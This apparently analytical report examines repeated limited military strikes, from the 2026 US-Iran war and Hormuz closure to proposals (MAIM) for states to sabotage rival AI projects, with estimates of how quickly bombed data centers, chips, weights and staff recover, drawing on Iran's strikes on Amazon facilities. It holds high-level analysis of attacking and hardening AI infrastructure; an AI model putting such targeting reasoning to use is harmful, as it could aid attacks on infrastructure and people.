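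In an interview for Cohen (2026), *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, who worked for the Israel Atomic Energy Commission for more than four decades, said it was not certain that the bombing would delay Iran's nuclear program by more than "another two or three years". He thinks Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs, and most if not all of the equipment. His estimate is close to the one to two years that the Pentagon estimated after the twelve-day war of June 2025, although the 2026 campaign was much longer and heavier. The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but there is no sign in them that the heavier bombing caused a much longer delay.

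### The cost of a round

The US Defense Department estimated its military spending on the war at $48.3 billion as of November 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month. Much of that presumably went on the opening campaign. A strike like the one on Larak Island costs very little by itself, especially if a single drone carried it out, as Iranian media reported. But the United States had more than 50,000 service members in the Middle East in September, and it needed many of them for the blockade and for protecting ships between strikes. As with the no-fly zones over Iraq, the full cost of the strikes includes the cost of keeping the surrounding forces in place.

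Interceptors may be a tighter limit than money. Jordan reported intercepting eight missiles after the August 30 strike, and ten of the 13 it counted in its airspace after the September 1 strikes. Even at one interceptor per missile stopped, defending one country took 18 interceptors in a few days, in an exchange that began when American forces destroyed two launchers. The United States and its allies have to replace those interceptors before the next round, and Iran can choose how many missiles to fire.

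The heaviest loss of life came in the spring, when the war killed thousands of people. UNICEF had reported the deaths of 300 children by March 12. Where casualty reports exist, the limited strikes were much less deadly. Iranian media reported two dead and two wounded on Larak Island. By early December, 24 seafarers and a port worker had died in the crisis in the strait.

A military budget leaves out the war's costs to shipping and oil markets. By June 11, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had confirmed 46 attacks on ships, and about 1,000 vessels with 20,000 crew were stranded in the Gulf. The closure of the strait caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record and raised fuel prices and inflation around the world. Each limited strike risked prolonging that disruption, although limited strikes had not caused it. Noll points out that the United States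 needs the strait to be reliably open, whereas Iran only has to make shipowners believe it is dangerous.

The war harmed the Gulf states, most of which could not control it. After Israel bombed Iran's largest gas field in March, Iran attacked the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant, in Qatar. It also hit Kuwait's main airport and Amazon's data centers elsewhere in the Gulf. During the limited rounds, it mostly fired at US bases in these countries. By December, Gulf governments had therefore become some of the most active mediators, and officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates met Vance that month to try to revive negotiations.

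The war was also unpopular with American voters, gasoline was expensive, and the Republicans lost control of Congress in November. Noll suggests that mowing the grass appealed to Trump because it avoided an occupation and a large ground force. But a leader who starts such a policy can leave most of the burden to successors only if the early rounds are easy to bear, and these were not.

If Iran's ability to attack ships recovers in about a month, the United States would need around twelve rounds of strikes a year to suppress it. If each round carried, for illustration, a 5% chance of restarting the full war, the chance of getting through a year without restarting it would be about 54%.

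### Would repeated strikes push Iran toward a bomb?

Mona Yacoubian, who directs the Middle East program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued against this policy in the spring, before the United States had tried it. In CSIS's *Why "Mowing the Grass" Won't Work in Iran*, she writes that Iran has more than 90 million people, highly enriched uranium and practical control of the strait. She argues that even a badly weakened Iran would have enough drones and missiles to disrupt shipping and Gulf economies whenever it was attacked, and that repeated strikes would convince its leaders that only a nuclear weapon, perhaps a crude one, could protect them for good.

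The first prediction has held up well. Iran answered even the small strike on Larak Island with ballistic missiles, and its attacks on shipping resumed after each pause. Cooper's claim that the July strikes significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships is believable, and US forces were able to clear the main shipping lane of mines in August. But the benefit wore off within weeks. A government that needs the strait open all year gains from a few quieter weeks only if it uses them to reach a settlement or set up a lasting defense of the route.

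The prediction about a bomb is harder to judge. By September, Iran's case for building one might have been growing stronger, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). The attackers had also killed Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and his son Mojtaba now led the country. But no repairs were visible at the three main nuclear sites by July, and the work at Pickaxe Mountain could be meant to protect equipment rather than to use it quickly.

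Yacoubian's argument also contains a tension. If Iran can frighten its enemies by closing the strait, it already has a powerful deterrent and less need for a bomb. The threat of closure did not prevent the war, but the damage the closure did to the world economy gave Washington a good reason to avoid another full-scale campaign.

Strikes that protect shipping in the strait for a month could therefore raise the long-term nuclear risk, even if they never hit a nuclear site. Each radar, launcher and boat that the United States destroys weakens Iran's conventional deterrent, which strengthens the case for a nuclear one. The effect would be smaller if Iran expected the strikes to end with a settlement than if it expected them to continue indefinitely.

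## Threats to sabotage rival AI projects, 2025 and 2026

Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, answered American and Israeli bombs with missiles and by closing the Strait of Hormuz. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. In March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such states could deter each other from racing ahead in AI by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

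### Why attack an AI program at all

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large to close.

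Hendrycks and Khoja add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example, which is another instance of the commitment problem. Rivals also have a motive for sabotage that they don't have with nuclear programs, because the state building the system might lose control of it and endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

James Fearon, whose 1995 model set out the commitment problem, doubts that the power shift would be so large. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has. An attempt to destroy a whole nuclear arsenal at once would have to work the first time, without a realistic test. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race would be worse off but could still deter its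 rival, so it would have little reason to launch a desperate attack.

Powell's condition for preventive war also counts against a full-scale attack. A patient declining state would not choose a war that destroyed at least half of what was at stake, even if its rival's chance of winning were about to rise from zero to certainty. A nuclear war would surely destroy that much, so a state that fears a rival's AI has reason to look for something well short of war.

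However, leaders may believe the worst and act on that belief. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that desperate states have started disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941, and that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. He also allows that China may not want to attack and might prefer to let American companies reach the goal first, learn from them, and put the technology to better use.

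### From espionage to physical attack

MAIM includes a series of increasingly severe actions, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities that reach beyond AI. The milder actions give the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to tell each other which projects they would attack, to build data centers away from cities, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals could no longer reach them.

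Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM but also say it already describes the AI superpowers' situation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spies and military hackers need no special reason to break into a rival's AI companies, that most of these companies have weak security, and that the largest data centers give off too much heat to be built underground easily.

A state may be able to sabotage a rival's AI project without having threatened to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why states were not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop each other's progress. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, observe that governments treat training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles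 at a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but deterrence is not yet the default if officials still have to change their minds for it to work.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate if attacked, but under MAIM a state attacks because its rival is making progress. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

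### After the threat has failed

MAIM succeeds if nobody has to carry out the threat. This corresponds to the deterrence equilibrium in Gibilisco's model, in which the target never builds because it expects a strike. A policy of repeated strikes begins after deterrence has failed, when the attacker has struck, the target has started again, and the attacker has to decide how to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts" in September 2025, between the American attacks of June 2025 and February 2026. The comparison fits MAIM's sabotage better than its deterrence, because Iran kept its program through years of threats and started rebuilding after it was bombed.

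Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, explain why a state might continue its AI program despite a threat of sabotage. The state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or it ignores the threat and suffers an attack. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the threat gives the state little reason to stop.

Some simple arithmetic shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let V be the value of success to the target, k the cost of an attempt, and s the chance that an attempt survives sabotage. The target goes ahead if

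sV > k

If a country values success at 50 times the cost of trying, sabotage must work more than 98% of the time to deter it. After a successful attack the requirement rises, because the country still has its knowledge and perhaps some of its equipment. If starting again costs half as much as the original attempt, sabotage must work more than 99% of the time. If the attacker also imposes a separate punishment, worth ten times the cost of the original attempt, whenever it stops a project, sabotage that works about 82% of the time is enough to deter the first attempt. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from blocking the project toward punishing the country, which is more likely to lead to war.

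Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it kept fortifying its program and rejected every demand for openness, other states would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify. If a target restarts its program after a physical attack, the attacker can accept the program, attack again or widen the conflict. The United States faced this choice with Iran in July 2026.

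MIRI thinks that most sabotage would only slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy. In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides have continued at a slower pace. One essayist had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise. These exercises are weak evidence about real programs, but their results resemble what happened in Gaza and Iran.

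Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, ask directly whether repeated sabotage would work. They suspect the attacker could run out of methods, because each attack uses one up and the target strengthens its defenses. They describe a "threat of sabotage" regime in which states keep AI weak by threatening each other's projects, and they rate its risk of war as high. For the regime to last, each side must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project before it secretly gets too far ahead. States could gain more time by dismantling some data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

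Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for only some years, until states can agree on verifiable limits. That is much easier than striking indefinitely. If a treaty were two years away, one or two successful attacks might delay a rival's project for long enough. But the victim would still have to be willing to sign, and Iran's reaction to being bombed during negotiations suggests that it might not be.

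### Seeing the line before a rival crosses it

Hendrycks's clearest proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that a state that waited for this would be acting at the last possible moment. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so there is no particular day when the line is crossed. A rival can also advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Setting the line earlier is difficult because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers can improve a model considerably after training it.

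AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that governments monitoring rival AI projects will watch chips, data centers and computing power because they can count them, and will miss better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than leading American models cost. The essay also describes the opposite error, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognize the critical threshold in time.

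Spying on a rival's AI project can give the rival good reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it. An agent who learns how close a company is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the company cannot tell monitoring from theft. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that an attacker who cannot see a rival's progress clearly sometimes strikes without proof.

After each strike on a data center, the attacker would have to judge whether the repaired building was running an office assistant or training the next dangerous model, because the same chips can do both. Inspectors could tell the difference, but Iraq and Iran both show how hard it is to keep inspectors in a country that is being bombed.

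Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone can recognize a nationwide blackout, while two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a company's research is 80% or 100% automated.

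In the longer term, they propose inspections, including checks on where chips are and what data centers are doing. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting these inspections. MIRI finds this circular because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. Barnett and Scher add that AI companies would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in.

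MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of compute in data centers, both of which are far easier to see. An attacker enforcing that line would have more warning, but would be threatening force over equipment that also runs hospitals and banks, and would delay many of AI's benefits.

### If large data centers become unnecessary

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) prefers cooperation to racing and is open to carefully designed deterrence, but expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. Sabotage does little to prevent researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. As these gains accumulate and developers learn to spread training across many sites, a project may be able to surpass today's most advanced models without a large data center. An attacker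 would then have to find many small sites instead of watching a few enormous ones.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM suggests that states might agree to keep their computing concentrated and exposed, even after they no longer need to concentrate it, because each would gain from being able to stop the other. The agreement would be hard to maintain because a state could secretly keep a dispersed reserve and run a project its rival could not reach. As algorithms improved, that reserve could be smaller.

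States may also lose some means of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI projects could use their own AI systems to find and fix security flaws until hacking and covert sabotage hardly worked, which would leave states with only missiles to enforce MAIM. They call this dangerously unstable because a government could mistakenly conclude that a rival was training a decisive model in a particular data center, fire on it, and risk a nuclear war.

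They also point out that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. Each must think the others see advanced AI as a mortal danger and would attack to stop it. A leader who does not believe this might approve a project without realizing it could provoke an attack. Still, they do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater.

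### A second and third strike on a nuclear power

A target can try to deter sabotage the way it deters other attacks. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might respond with a nuclear strike to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer risking American dominance in AI to risking nuclear war. Mueller thinks both countries' nuclear arsenals strongly discourage large attacks. He is equally sure that a nuclear response is very unlikely below some level of violence, although nobody can know beforehand exactly where that level is. Attacks quiet enough to stay below it may also do less damage.

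Repetition makes this trade-off steadily worse for the attacker. A covert operation may succeed once, but the victim then repairs the weakness. To get the same delay again, the attacker may need a method that is more destructive or easier to trace. Israel could bomb similar workshops in Gaza with similar aircraft for years, but an attacker that tried to hold down a nuclear power's AI program would probably have to escalate each time, without knowing where the limit was.

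A sabotage campaign against a rival's AI projects would also lack the advantages that made repeated strikes possible elsewhere. Once Israel had broken Iran's air defenses, it could return with far fewer aircraft. Israel and the United States also used blockades to slow rebuilding between rounds. Neither the United States nor China could do these things to the other without starting the great war that limited strikes are meant to avoid. Mazarr argues that neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think hitting a few weak points would be enough, because the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. This may be true of a first attack, but a government that had lost its supply once would have good reason to stockpile chips and find other sources.

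The target might treat a first attack as a warning or the work of a reckless faction, and respond with a protest or a limited cyberattack of its own. It would see a second attack as part of a policy, and would have to assume that the attacks would continue until it gave up its program or made the attacker stop. By then, its leaders might have publicly promised to retaliate. If the attacker used missiles, the target could not be sure in the first few minutes what they carried.

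Even a tiny chance of nuclear war could account for most of the expected cost of a strike. Suppose a strike costs $10 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war that does $100 trillion of damage, which is probably an underestimate. That risk adds $100 billion to the expected cost of each strike. After a bad round in Gaza, Israeli planners could accept a painful loss and try again, but an attacker whose strike started a nuclear war would have no chance to apply what it learned.

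### When each side can reach the other's program

Hamas had no way to threaten an Israeli program of the same kind, and Iran could do little to Israel's or America's nuclear work. With AI, each side has a program that the other could attack. Suppose one country is three months ahead, and its rival carries out a strike that sets the leader back by six months. The rival now leads by three months and has the more dangerous program. If the first country responds with an equally effective strike, both have lost six months and the first country is again three months ahead.

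The threat of retaliation in kind should make a leading state hesitate to strike, since it has the more valuable program to lose. The threat has less effect on a state that is behind, which Mueller compares to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. Even an equal exchange would give the trailing state six more months before the leader could reach superintelligence. The threat is therefore weakest against the state with the strongest motive to attack. It would hardly matter to a country such as Russia, whose AI program is weak, and which Hendrycks and Khoja say might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models. To deter such states, the leader would have to threaten something other than their AI, which would risk escalation.

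A state might also attack because it expects to be attacked. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government thinks its rival is about to strike and decides to go first. The pressure to strike first depends on what the strike would destroy. If it damages data centers but leaves the victim's missiles and hackers untouched, the victim can hit back just as hard, and going first gains little. If states come to rely on their most advanced AI for cyberattack and defense, the same strike could also disarm the victim, and waiting would become much more dangerous.

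Mutual vulnerability could still produce a rough balance. If each state attacked the other's program whenever it reached a certain level, both programs would stay below that level as long as the attacks worked and nobody escalated. The two governments could get the same result without violence by agreeing to stay below it, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement, as in Schram's models of limited force. Barnett and Scher hope that states under threat of sabotage would build enough monitoring to make such an agreement possible.

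Several analysts at RAND would rather make AI programs harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses and protects its own systems and keeps pace with the other's research. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give either side total control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

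Resilience would shorten the delay from each strike and so make repeated strikes less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that it would also leave the race unchecked, since rivals could no longer see or stop a project that frightened them. How much this matters depends largely on whether Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, because a small lead is tolerable only if it stays small. The transition would also be dangerous, because protecting a country's AI takes years, and a rival that expects to lose its ability to strike has a reason to strike before then.

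## What a strike on an AI program destroys, and how fast it returns

The importance of protecting AI programs rather than leaving them exposed depends on how quickly a damaged program recovers. A strike on a data center destroys buildings, power equipment and chips. An AI program also needs model weights, the methods and code that produced them, and skilled people, and most of these can be elsewhere during the strike.

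The first wartime evidence comes from 2026, when Iran attacked data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to businesses and governments.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Early on March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Shortly afterward, a drone that came down nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* counted about 60 AWS services down in the region at first.

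Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose. Its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and its drones could easily hit a building that large, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI. RUSI adds that nobody had used physical force against public cloud infrastructure before. An Iranian news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the site's support for the American military. AWS does run some military work, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude, but it is unclear whether the attacks interrupted any of it, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The attacks did interrupt banking, payments and food delivery.

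Amazon had designed its network to survive the loss of a building. It groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones are separate sites within 100 kilometers of each other, and if one fails, the others can take over its work. This protects customers against a fire or a power cut, but not against an enemy that can strike anywhere in the region. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

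Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again on March 23 (Bensinger 2026, *Amazon Says AWS’s Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity*). An Iranian strike reportedly damaged it again around April 1 (Pattanaik 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Two days later, Kantrowitz (2026), in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*, quoted an internal message telling Amazon staff to give the Bahrain and Dubai regions lower priority. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and the region was already offline.

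Amazon's forecasts worsened over the same months. On March 3 it reported progress at the UAE sites. On April 30 it said repairs in both countries would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* pointed out that starting repairs was risky because the truce might fail, and that a chip shortage could delay replacement equipment. On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore data and resources stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones.

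Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes notices in which Amazon says it has permanently lost some customers' data, but is replacing equipment in the UAE and still working on the other two zones there. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. That region has been completely offline since April, so the outage will probably last at least nine months. Some reports read more into the notices and took them to mean that the buildings were beyond repair. For example, Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) states that Amazon cannot restart several sites.

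The bombs were only part of the reason for such a long delay. Iran kept attacking, Amazon could not tell whether the war was over, and most of the customers had already gone elsewhere, so the company had little reason to hurry. A government that believed its survival depended on a data center would take more risks to repair it.

### Customers who left within days

Most of Amazon's customers recovered long before its buildings were repaired. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). EnterpriseAM, a business news service and AWS customer, reported within days that Careem, the delivery app Talabat and several financial services were running again. EnterpriseAM had brought back its own website by moving to another region and restoring missing data by hand.

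Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down at that point. Laws often require banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf to keep their data inside the country. According to Christian, they could not legally move to a working region abroad, so they had to wait for the local one. The outage was worst for customers who had not copied their data elsewhere or were not allowed to.

A secret AI project might resemble the bank more than the delivery app. A government might keep its model weights in one or two guarded places to stop rivals from stealing them, which would make a single attack more likely to destroy every copy.

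The Amazon sites were general cloud data centers, so they are a weaker guide to what would happen if an attacker hit a frontier training site, where a company develops its most advanced models. A delivery app runs on a modest number of servers, which Amazon could find in Europe or the United States, but a frontier training run needs an enormous number of specialized chips working together. According to Quartz (2026), only five data centers of a gigawatt or more were due to come online in 2026, each with a different operator, so a company that lost one could not expect to find another unused.

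Large AI companies use many of their chips to answer customers' requests, and after an attack they could move some of those chips to research. They would lose revenue, but the attacker would gain less time than the damage would suggest.

### Five parts of a program

| Part | Does destroying a data center remove it? | What exists elsewhere | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Yes | Other sites, mostly in use | About 1 to 3.6 years for a new large site; months or longer for repairs |
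| Chips | Yes, those at the site | Chips at other sites or on order | Weeks if the owner can divert some; much longer if it must wait for new ones |
| Model weights | Only if there is no other copy | Backups, and public copies of open-weight models | Hours or days with a copy; another training run without one |
| Methods and code | Rarely | Backups, staff computers, published papers | Hours or days |
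| Skilled people | Rarely | Rival companies and universities | Months to hire, years to train |

The construction times come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centers through satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the range of just over one year to 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was intended to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. The other entries in the last column are rough judgments.

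Rebuilding a bombed site may be faster than building a new one, since the owner already has the land, the permits and perhaps a working power connection. But Epoch AI's figures are for peacetime construction, mostly in the United States, and Amazon's experience suggests that the threat of another attack can delay repairs as much as the damage does.

Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026. If Amazon spent all of that on AI data centers at Epoch AI's price, it would add five gigawatts in a year, and losing one gigawatt would set it back by about two and a half months of building.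 A program that grows this fast soon exceeds its capacity before the strike, even if the damaged site never reopens.

However, even a buyer with enough money can't get chips that haven't been made yet. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI computing capacity is. During a shortage, one buyer's replacement chips are taken from another buyer's order. A government could use its powers to supply its most important AI project first, leaving fewer chips for banks, universities and online shops. An attacker might then have to destroy most of the country's AI chips, not just the ones the project was using, to hold the project back. The replacements might also be newer and faster than the chips destroyed.

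Model weights, at the other extreme, are easy to back up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Even a model ten times larger would fit on a few drives. If the developer keeps a copy at another site, the model survives an attack on the data center. An attack during training does more damage, because the developer has to resume from the latest saved version that survived. If that version is a week old, the developer loses a week's work and then has to find chips to continue.

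Developers can copy code just as easily, and many of the methods behind it are in published papers or known to people who have changed employers. The permanent loss of data in Bahrain shows that people don't always make copies. But copying takes little effort, and any program that expected an attack would do it, so an attacker could count on destroying weights or code at most once.

People take longest to replace, but AI researchers seldom work in data centers, so an attacker would have to target them separately, as Israel did with scientists in Iran. Most AI researchers are civilians living in large cities. Past attacks on weapons scientists suggest that targeting researchers would delay a program rather than end it. The effect on AI should be even smaller, because several competing companies employ people who know much the same things. If AI systems take over AI research, as Hendrycks and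 Khoja expect, a program will depend less on its staff and more on its chips.

### How far behind the followers are

Even a target that lost every model it owned could download another. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) uses scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

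The gap depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more than general test scores to a government worried about attacks. Both figures compare public models, and the real gap could be larger because companies may have stronger models they have not released.

These lags limit what strikes can take away. A target with enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps at least that model's capabilities, even if it loses all its own files. If public models will have the dangerous capability in three to seven months, the attacker gains only those months. Nuclear programs have no equivalent. Iraq, for example, could not get a working centrifuge plant from a public source after the 1981 strike.

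The lags are less informative about how quickly a struck program would reach a capability that nobody has yet, because followers can study a leader's published results and train their own models on the answers the leader's models give. A country that was leading when it was struck would have nobody to copy. Running a downloaded model also takes far less compute than training its successor, so a struck country could keep today's abilities but lose its chance to reach the next ones first.

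### The same result from fewer chips

Better methods also reduce the compute that a program has to rebuild. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a program that took two years to rebuild would need only an eighth of the compute it had lost to match its old results.

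It might not need to rebuild at all. If a strike leaves a share u of the target's compute, and the requirement halves every H months, the surviving chips can do what the whole program used to do after

H × log₂(1/u) months

| Share of compute destroyed | Requirement halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 10 months | 16 months | 28 months |
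| 90% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

Destroying half of a country's AI compute would delay its AI program by less than a year at the central rate, even if the country never replaced a chip. Destroying 90% would delay it by more than two years, but replacement chips would shorten that delay considerably.

The formula probably understates the delay after a very destructive attack. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a country that had lost nine-tenths of its compute would find fewer new methods and depend more on discoveries made abroad. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that much of the algorithmic progress since 2012 comes from methods that help most at large scale, and that progress for small models has been far slower than earlier estimates implied. A program that had to work on scattered small sites might therefore take longer to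 recover than the table suggests.

These estimates also cover only the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. They do not measure how fast the compute needed to run thousands of copies of a model falls. That rate matters if the danger lies in many copies working as AI researchers rather than in one capable model. The estimates also end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on models that reason at length before answering.

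### Compute in a few places

China would find it hard to replace a large loss of AI chips quickly, which strengthens the case for strikes. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. It has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026). China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work.

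Electricity also limits where the largest sites can go. Thirty gigawatts of data centers would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The United States and China can meet this demand more easily. Other countries can still build a few gigawatt-scale sites, but they could not readily restart a lost frontier program at a spare site at home.

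The Horinger figure also weakens the case for strikes, though, when compared with Raschka's estimate. By the formula above, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute should be about two and a half years behind, yet the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind. Much of the difference may arise because Chinese companies have sites other than Horinger, some rent chips abroad, and they learn from the leaders. Even so, China has stayed close to the front although its largest sites are much smaller than the leader's, so destroying another country's largest sites would not necessarily set it back by years.

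### Data centers under mountains

Data centers are concentrated partly by choice, and the UAE was already reconsidering that choice. It had planned a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. After the Iranian attacks, officials began to revise the plan, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They now favored a network of sites across the country, some underground, with air defenses. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains.

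The plan was not final. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. The first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster, was to stay in place with extra protection. Iran had already named it as a possible target in April. Nobody had settled how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

The Emirati plan does not refute Hendrycks and Khoja's point about heat, since officials were considering burying only some of the facilities. Cost may be a smaller obstacle than the price of bunkers suggests. Hardened bunkers cost more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to a bunker developer quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. But computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of every $44 billion spent, by Epoch AI's figures, so doubling the cost of everything else would raise the total by only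 about a third. Dispersed sites are harder to use for one large training run, and tunnels take time to dig. Burying a program therefore delays it by some months, but the next strike will probably do less damage.

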